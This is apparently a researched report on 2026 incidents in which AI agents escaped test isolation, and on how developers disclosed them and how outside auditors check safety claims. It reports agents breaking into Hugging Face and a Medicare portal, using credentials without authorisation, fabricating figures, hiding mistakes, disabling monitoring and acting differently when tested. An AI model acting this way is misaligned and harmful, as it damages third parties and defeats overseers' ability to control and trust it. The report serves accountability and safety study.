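| German wiki (OpenAI) | By June | Probably the wiki's moderators | Weeks before September | — | 4 September |
| AISI's test (OpenAI and another developer) | 25–28 July | AISI | 3 August (OpenAI) | — | By 4 August |
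| Irregular's test (OpenAI) | — | Irregular | 29 July | By 4 August | By 4 August |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | — | By 30 July | — | 30 July |
| Meta | Months before disclosure | — | By 5 August | — | 5 August |
| Google | May | — | By September | — | September, after a press report |

Most rows concern OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A developer that searches harder or publishes more will appear in more rows, so the table can't show whose agents misbehave most.

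### Hugging Face found the intruder first

Hugging Face discovered the break-in through its own monitoring, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents entered its main systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July, according to the company's later timeline, which the blogger Dubach summarises. Hugging Face therefore detected the attack within about two days. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible.

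OpenAI's technical report describes how the company found out that the agents that breached Hugging Face were its own. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI staff to investigate agents taking a test of hacking skill. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because of the attack, so the companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted.

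OpenAI might have made the connection without Hugging Face's announcement, because the alert came from activity on OpenAI's own systems. But Hugging Face's investigation let OpenAI confirm the connection within a day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should have had no access. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to a test in which agents were exchanging messages, but on-call staff advised that it could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. Staff made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July.

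OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders responding to the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The hospital in the earlier sponge example had a similar problem, since most of the facts were already in its files or known to its staff, but nobody had put them together.

OpenAI's detection delay therefore depends on which failure we count. OpenAI took nine days to trace the attack on Hugging Face's main systems to its own agents. But agents had broken out of their isolation by 26 May, 55 days before OpenAI traced the attack. If the internal team's observation in late May counts as the discovery, the delay was close to zero, and OpenAI had the information for most of those 55 days but didn't act on it.

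### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

OpenAI learned of the breach in August, while reviewing old training incidents after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. The article draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian Parliament.

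OpenAI waited another four weeks before telling anyone in Australia about the security hole in the government server. On 10 September, it emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff, who had not known about the weakness, saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on 15 September.

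OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before informing people. Hugging Face's staff published within days of detecting the attack, although they were still assessing the damage. Kwon accepted that it would have been better to inform people with only partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

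The Australian government caused part of the delay in telling the public. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. On 18 September, a Services Australia official wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breaches in late September. Telling the affected organisation doesn't ensure that the public finds out, because that organisation may have its own reasons to keep a break-in quiet.

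Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and had reported another breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than the 83 days between the Medicare breach and the email. But OpenAI made the New South Wales report in the week before it faced the inquiry, so the report is weak evidence of how the company will behave under less scrutiny.

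### The German wiki

Outside researchers exposed the next case. DSEwiki, a German website for software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years before AI agents began filling it with posts. Moderators started deleting the pages in June. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts and rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They published their report on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

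The researchers could do this without OpenAI's cooperation because the edit history belonged to the wiki. The history also gave clues about what OpenAI knew. According to Fortune (2026), the posts stopped abruptly after people or entities tied to known OpenAI web addresses visited the wiki. From this, the researchers inferred that employees had probably learned about the activity and shut the agents down. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks and said nothing.

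OpenAI defended itself by describing the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning a model had acted against its instructions or intended goals. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, the company had treated the Hugging Face attack as a traditional security incident because it affected the security of OpenAI and others. It saw the wiki incident as similar to misalignment it had already disclosed.

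This distinction has some merit, but it is a poor reason for saying nothing. Hugging Face lost control of credentials and private data, whereas the wiki mostly received unwanted posts. Still, the wiki's moderators had to clean up after somebody's agents, and with earlier disclosure the public would have learned that OpenAI's agents could write to sites they were not supposed to use. The outside reviewers OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face attack did not fill this gap, because they examined only about a week of activity.

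Five days after the researchers' report, Nolan (2026) described further cases in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. The same day, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a "more sprawling and significant campaign" by the agents than the company had disclosed. OpenAI also emailed Services Australia that day, California time. The publicity may have led OpenAI to send the email sooner, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

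### Cases that outside testers found

In a test that began on 25 July, AISI gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, and told them which systems were off limits. On 28 July, its monitoring detected unusual data transfers from the test. AISI contained the activity in about an hour and told OpenAI on 3 August. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI identified 19 events in which agents had gone beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others involved models from another developer.

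Irregular had meant to run its test without internet access but set it up wrongly. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model attacked the real one. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, and OpenAI published an account of both testers' incidents on 4 August.

An outside tester has less reason than the developer to keep quiet about a model's behaviour. But AISI and Irregular had also designed the tests that went wrong, so reporting the failures meant admitting their own mistakes. AISI said it had not clearly told the agents how they could use the internet, and that this might have contributed.

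Irregular also told other developers about related incidents in the same testing environment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its three breaches the day after Irregular notified OpenAI. The timing makes a connection between the two events plausible but does not prove it.

Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that, after the Hugging Face attack, the company had also searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for breaches of Australian government websites and found none. This is reassuring if the search would have detected such a breach, but outsiders don't know how often it would have.

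### How long discovery and disclosure took

The next table separates how long the developer took to discover each failure from how long it then took to tell others. It omits the German wiki, Irregular's test and Meta because it is unclear when those failures began.

| Case | From the start to the developer's discovery | From discovery to telling the affected party | From discovery to telling the public |
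|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | The same day | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | Six weeks or more |
| AISI's test | 9 days, of which AISI knew for the last 6 | — | 1 day |
| Anthropic, first breach | 3 to 4 months for discovery and disclosure together | — | See previous column |
| Google | 3 to 5 months for discovery and disclosure together | — | See previous column |

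OpenAI may have taken longer to disclose the Medicare breach than the table shows, because its staff had documented the breach by 12 August and possibly earlier.

On 16 September, OpenAI published six more reports of misalignment along with a new policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. In one case, a model answering a question about earnings in a California county used somebody's access key without authorisation, then made up figures when it failed to get the real ones. According to the discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI had known about the access-key case for 114 days, since 25 May. It had known for 69 days about a model that hid its mistakes from users, and for 38 days about the most recent case.

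Discovery could be even slower. In one of the six reports, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates such an upload to October 2025. If this is the same upload that Financial Express says OpenAI discovered on 25 May 2026, it went unnoticed for about seven months. OpenAI discovered at least three of the six cases on 25 May, which suggests that a single review found several old failures.

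The Indian Express notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also took months to report similar incidents.

Under OpenAI's new policy, any employee can report a suspected case to its safety teams. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. It sets no deadline for complex cases, which include those where it may have to notify a third party. Under the written policy, OpenAI could therefore delay disclosing a breach like the one at Medicare indefinitely. Kwon's later promise to tell affected organisations immediately would fix this if OpenAI keeps it.

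### Which failures did developers conceal?

The German wiki episode is the most likely case of concealment. If Reuters is right, OpenAI's leaders knew about it for weeks, and the public learned of it only because outsiders found it. The moderators had a fair claim to know who was filling their site. But OpenAI says it considered the episode similar to behaviour it had already disclosed, and the evidence does not show that it meant to hide the episode from the moderators.

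The Medicare breach went unnoticed until August. OpenAI then took at least four weeks to report it, which was too long, but the agency would probably not have found the breach itself. OpenAI could easily have concealed the breach, so its conduct seems better described as delay than concealment.

OpenAI also did not notice its role in the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, and it disclosed that role quickly afterwards. The warnings in May and June show poor communication inside OpenAI, and possibly poor judgement, but not an attempt to hide the attack. OpenAI was likewise unaware of the failures that AISI and Irregular found until the testers reported them.

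The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases can't be classified without knowing when each company discovered its failure. If an agent broke into a website in May and the developer disclosed it in September, the developer may have been slow to find the breach but quick to disclose it, or it may have known since May and kept silent for four months. Google confirmed its failure after journalists reported it, but that doesn't show how long Google had known.

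### Cases that are missing

These tables include only cases that somebody found and made public. The delays they show are therefore probably shorter than the true average, because breaches that take longer to come to light are more likely to be missing.

For example, suppose breaches take 12 months on average to become public, with the same chance of exposure every month. Only about 34% of breaches that occurred in mid-June would be public by mid-November. Those would have taken an average of 2.3 months to come out, so anyone who looked only at them would think disclosure was about five times as fast as it was.

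OpenAI's own search shows that many cases have not received public attention. The company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. According to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*, it expects its review of about 50 petabytes of data to take months. The review uses around 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. It covers data only from November 2025 onwards, so it won't find earlier failures.

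OpenAI also used what it had learned from the Hugging Face attack to improve its automated monitoring for similar behaviour. That is a sensible place to start, but agents might have misbehaved in ways that nobody thought to look for.

Outsiders could help measure how much the review misses. Suppose researchers independently find 12 affected websites and a trusted third party compares them with OpenAI's confidential list. If nine are on the list, the review has caught about three-quarters of the cases that outsiders could find. It has probably caught a smaller share of all cases, because outsiders can find only breaches that leave public traces, and those may also be easier for OpenAI to find. Services Australia had not noticed any trace of the Medicare breach.

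### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company misled the public about the safety of its testing and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning it harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

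CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Some of these may have been losses of control that affected nobody outside the company, so the figure doesn't mean that OpenAI's agents carried out 80 successful cyberattacks. It is also compatible with OpenAI's warnings to more than 100 organisations, since a single incident might affect many organisations.

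If the complaint reports the figure accurately, it is still important because it comes from the company with the best records. The state would have obtained a count of failures that the public could not have compiled from the cases OpenAI had described in detail. But calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as a loss of control.

Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI before suing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, his office says the full scope of the problem remains unknown because OpenAI has not answered the office's "detailed questions". The office also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, so it now relies on tips as well as its own demands for records.

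According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also cited in the complaint OpenAI's own October report that agents used inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. An agent that can do this may damage the records that a later review depends on, so the failures OpenAI has found by searching its logs could be easier to detect than the ones it hasn't found.

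OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had worked extensively and transparently to understand and address misalignment. He said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created its disclosure framework, and would keep working with the attorney general.

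Other developers have reported breaches too, so a comparison of safety practices would require evidence about all of them. But similar failures at other developers don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI made misleading statements about its own testing.

California wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two OpenAI defendants, these penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count violations differently, but if the total were around $400,000, the other remedies would matter much more to OpenAI. No court had ruled on the allegations when California filed the suit.

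### A complaint based on public documents

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, found a different kind of possible failure without access to any of OpenAI's records. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. In September, the group compared the framework OpenAI published in May with the reports it released with its later models.

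The framework commits OpenAI to assess each new model in four areas: cyberattacks, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each area, OpenAI must assign a risk tier from one to three, which determines the precautions it will take. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that no tiers appeared with the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

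OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with the law. It did publish assessments of GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach to serious risks. It says the newer document explains how its practices meet specific legal requirements.

This answers part of the complaint, because OpenAI did assess the models for some of the same dangers. It gave Astra the highest rating for cyber risk under the older policy, for example. But the Midas Project says the older policy contains no assessment of loss of control, the danger the Hugging Face attack had made most visible. In its general statement of confidence, OpenAI does not say where it assessed that risk.

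The missing tiers don't prove that OpenAI skipped the assessments, since it might have done them and kept them private. A regulator or court would have to decide whether keeping them private satisfies the law. A regulator could start by asking OpenAI for the tiers and the date it assigned each one.

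## Checking an AI developer's safety claims

The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with the company's reports because both are public. Few safety claims are that easy to check. If a developer claims that its agents rarely break into other people's systems, most of the evidence is in logs that only the developer holds.

The evidence a checker needs depends on the claim. A developer may claim that its model lacks a dangerous ability, that the model behaves well, that a safeguard works, or that the company did what it promised. A claim that the company's list of incidents is complete is of the last kind.

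| Claim about | Evidence against it | Evidence for it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a model can do ("it cannot help a novice make a biological weapon") | One clear success | Repeated failure by skilled testers with good tools and enough time | The unreleased model, ideally without its usual refusals. The public model is enough only for what the public can use |
| How a model behaves ("it does not deceive its users") | Clear cases of deception | Few or no cases in tests and in a large sample of real use | The model, its reasoning, training data and logs |
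| Whether a safeguard works ("our monitor stops rule-breaking agents") | A breach that gets past it | A high catch rate for planted breaches, including ones designed to evade it | The safeguard, its code, its alerts and the staff who run it |
| What the company did ("we have reported every serious incident") | A record or witness that contradicts it | Records from the time that agree with each other, and a separate search that finds nothing missing | Documents, logs and staff |

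### What a model can do

One success proves that a model can do something, but a failure could have several causes. The testers may have used poor tools or stopped too early, or the model may have refused a task it could have done. For an evaluation in June, OpenAI gave METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, the finished GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version. If the railfree version refuses less, as its name suggests, it helps testers tell whether the model can't do a task or is refusing to.

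METR could also read the model's raw reasoning, the text a model produces before answering. Even so, its measurement of the length of software tasks the model could complete depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

Testers often have little time. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days, mainly to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research. METR said it did not aim to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties (alignment means that a model does what its developers intend). The result is therefore not a general certificate of safety.

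SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, agreed to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five business days, narrowed its assessment, and ended up with four (WAMC, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Finding no dangerous ability in four days is only weak evidence that the model has none.

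Testing the public version also misses any version the company uses only internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers let METR test their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to assess whole companies at regular intervals, so that a developer could not avoid scrutiny of a model by not releasing it.

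### How a model behaves when it recognises a test

A model that behaves well in a test may not do so in ordinary use, because it may act differently when it recognises the test, much as Volkswagen's cars did. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment that the nonprofit research lab Transluce published in August 2026. Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company.

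The effects were small on average. But older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the person, and newer ones no longer do. Testers therefore can't use the reasoning to find and discard the tests in which a model recognised the person.

If a model may recognise when it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence for a developer's safety claim than it seems, though bad behaviour still counts against the claim. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 tests. If it recognised none of them as tests, the tester can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of similar situations. If it recognised 900 and would have behaved well in those regardless, only the other 100 are informative, and the limit rises to about 3%. If it recognised all 1,000, the tests provide no limit. The tester usually doesn't know how many the model recognised.

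Logs of real work are less exposed to this problem, although an agent may also suspect that someone is monitoring its real work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must find a way to sample a model when it doesn't think they are looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of past use don't help anyone anticipate new problems. He has a point, since a log records only what has already happened, and a developer would rather learn about a dangerous tendency before it does damage.

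Tests also have some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal. But he warned that it is very difficult to draw conclusions beyond the settings in which researchers tested a model.

### Whether a safeguard works

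Testers can measure a monitor by planting breaches for it to find. If it flags 95 out of 100, its true catch rate for breaches of that type is probably between 89% and 98%. This figure is of limited use if an agent looks for types of breach the monitor misses, so testers also have to try to get past the monitor themselves. This is much easier if they know how it works.

Anyone can try to talk a public chatbot out of its refusals, but outside testers need the company's permission to test a monitor that watches agents inside the company. With access, they can refute a claim that nothing gets past the monitor by evading it once, but they can't easily tell how many other weaknesses remain. If two teams search separately and find mostly different weaknesses, there are probably many more that neither team found. Researchers use the same reasoning to estimate how many cases are missing from both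 of two lists.

### Whether the company did what it said

A reviewer needs documents and witnesses to check claims about a developer's conduct. In 2025, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, Anthropic supplied existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. The documents included a draft critique of the report by one of Anthropic's teams. Such documents are particularly valuable because nobody wrote them for the reviewer, whereas a company can word its answers to a reviewer carefully.

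Chiodo told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. An employee can tell an auditor which ten documents matter, or mention a meeting that no one documented.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what private evidence can add. The section covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research, and Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already. A reader with only the public report would have struggled to reach either conclusion independently.

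### The *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for checking all four types of claim. It proposes that outside auditors with secure access to confidential information verify the leading AI developers' safety and security claims and judge the developers' systems and practices against outside standards. Without those standards, a company could easily pass an audit by claiming very little.

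Auditors would look at four groups of risks:

1. People misusing AI on purpose, for example in cyberattacks.
2. AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended.
3. Thieves stealing a model or its users' data.
4. Wider social effects, such as addiction to AI.

They would audit the whole company, including its computing hardware, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. The Hugging Face attack strongly supports this breadth, because the agents responsible were taking a test inside OpenAI. An audit of the company's public products could have found every product safe and still missed the agents.

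Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The last column of the table follows from their description of each level.

| Level | What auditors do | Status | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly examine a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, recommended as a starting point for all leading developers | The company may have misled the auditors, and there may be failures elsewhere in the company |
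| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers | Well-prepared deception, or failures in records the auditors did not see |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and examine more of the company | Not yet feasible | Deception, although it would be harder |
| AAL-4 | Examine the company thoroughly enough to rule out deception about anything material | Not yet feasible | Minor deception, and failures the company itself has not noticed |

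AAL-1 can rule out fairly simple errors, such as a published test score that auditors can't reproduce with the same model. AAL-2 could also reveal that a company's statements contradict its internal records. Auditors would need AAL-4 to rule out forgery of those records, a level of assurance that financial audits don't provide.

An honest company can still be unaware of its failures. OpenAI did not know about the Medicare breach until August, so a July audit that established only the company's honesty would have missed it. An AAL-4 audit would presumably examine the logs as well, but its findings would depend on how well the auditors searched them.

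Audit findings can go out of date quickly because a company can change a model or its safeguards within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. They would combine periodic in-depth audits with automated monitoring and extra reviews after serious incidents or new releases.

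The many contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all assess AI developers and could gain work from the plan, so the amount of auditing it recommends should be treated with some caution. But the contributors also admit that the plan's two highest levels don't yet work, which an organisation trying to sell audits might have preferred to leave out.

### The pilot at OpenAI

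From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. They found weaknesses that OpenAI then said it had fixed, though METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, according to the broadcaster CNA. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They wrote a 61-page report for the company and published a broad summary.

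To verify the fixes, someone would have to repeat the original attacks and then try variations, because a fix may block one attack but not a similar one. The results are also somewhat out of date, because they describe the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while the researchers worked.

Anthropic allowed a similar test before OpenAI did. In that three-week exercise, which METR published in its *Updates* in March, one METR employee also found new vulnerabilities. The two exercises suggest that a developer's own staff may not find every weakness, but they are too few to show which developer's monitoring is better.

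### The agreements of 16 November

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four organisations to work under the new programme. The blog thezvi quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it will have access to |
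|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its tests and monitors missed | Saved versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour and monitoring records |
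| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems, in terms that OpenAI has described only loosely |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts at a task. A model can learn to cheat this way if cheating earns the reward, so METR has good reason to look at the largest run. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a broader assessment of its monitoring, but the two organizations have not yet agreed on what it will cover.

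Goodfire's work is closer to technical help than to an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to fix problems, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

Transluce's assessment effectively checks OpenAI's own checks. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, with access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers should at least be able to see the gaps in Transluce's access.

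Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model, which would bring it closer to checking OpenAI's conduct.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo has the broadest task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developers' control over it or its successors. They will assess four claims:

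1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control.
2. Strong tests and deliberate provocation do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The claim about training is hard to confirm because one badly designed task among thousands could reward a model for evading its overseers. Apollo will see "relevant" training data, so its confidence should depend on who decides what is relevant. If OpenAI decides, Apollo will be much like someone auditing a clinic that chooses which patient files to hand over.

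Apollo could refute the claim about tests with one clear case, but finding none would be weaker evidence for the claim because the model might recognise the tests. This is less of a problem for the claim about internal use, but to check that claim properly, Apollo needs a sample of runs that OpenAI's monitors did not flag. OpenAI's description of the first stage mentions flagged behaviour, which excludes anything the monitors missed.

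The claim about detection affects how much evidence Apollo can get for the other claims. If a model can plan subversion without writing down recognisable reasoning, a search of its reasoning may find nothing whether or not it is planning subversion. Transluce's observation about newer models suggests that this is a realistic possibility.

### What critics say is missing

Critics mainly object that this access falls well short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the messaging service OpenAI's staff use (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Von Arx also said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees.

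Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, which would probably discourage an employee with a complaint about the company. Tips expose many failures that audits miss, so Apollo could lose some of its best leads.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. OpenAI also acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment covers less than METR had proposed.

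As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most serious gap. METR had wanted to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. It will look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed in one training run, and may learn something about incidents there. But nobody has agreed to check whether OpenAI's list of incidents is complete.

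Tomek Korbak worked with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI fired him. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He may have a grievance, but he also knew better than most people what outside assessors had asked for.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for the key safety claims.

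This is a reasonable defence of starting with a pilot. Nobody has much experience of giving six outsiders access to an AI company, and a first attempt that leaked trade secrets might well prevent another. But it doesn't explain why assessors can't read a selection of Slack messages on OpenAI's own devices under the same confidentiality rules. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one purpose of outside assessment, but those blind spots are likely to remain if the company chooses both the evidence and the witnesses.

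On Brundage and colleagues' scale, the four assessments look like AAL-1 with some of the deeper access of AAL-2. Each examines particular models, tests or training runs rather than the company as a whole.

### Anthropic's arrangements

In September, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty is to test Anthropic's models and safeguards. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's", so that evaluators could follow models through training, talk to staff and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. As described, this access would cover all four types of claim, including those about the company's conduct, but Anthropic said the exact details were "still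 being worked out".

The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That much money could pay for people to read a great many logs, but it doesn't show whether those people are independent.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models remain off limits. Privacy is a good reason to withhold customer data, but without that data METR can't independently search customers' conversations for harm.

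Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. The lowest is for narrow investigations, the middle tier lets evaluators see more, and METR has the highest. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing what Anthropic's August risk report says about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said its partnerships with organizations other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access. If that includes Faculty, Faculty did not yet have the access that Anthropic had described in September.

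### What METR found at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this work began well before the embedded evaluator programme and is separate from it. The investigation is still the best published example of what investigators can produce with deep access to a developer.

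METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI.

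These two figures measure different things, since a faster researcher doesn't produce proportionally faster progress if the next experiment still has to wait for a computer. But an evaluator with access only to staff might have formed a very different view from one with access only to scores. METR had access to both, so it could compare the two figures.

Outsiders can check much less than METR could. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

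### How many agent runs an auditor would have to check

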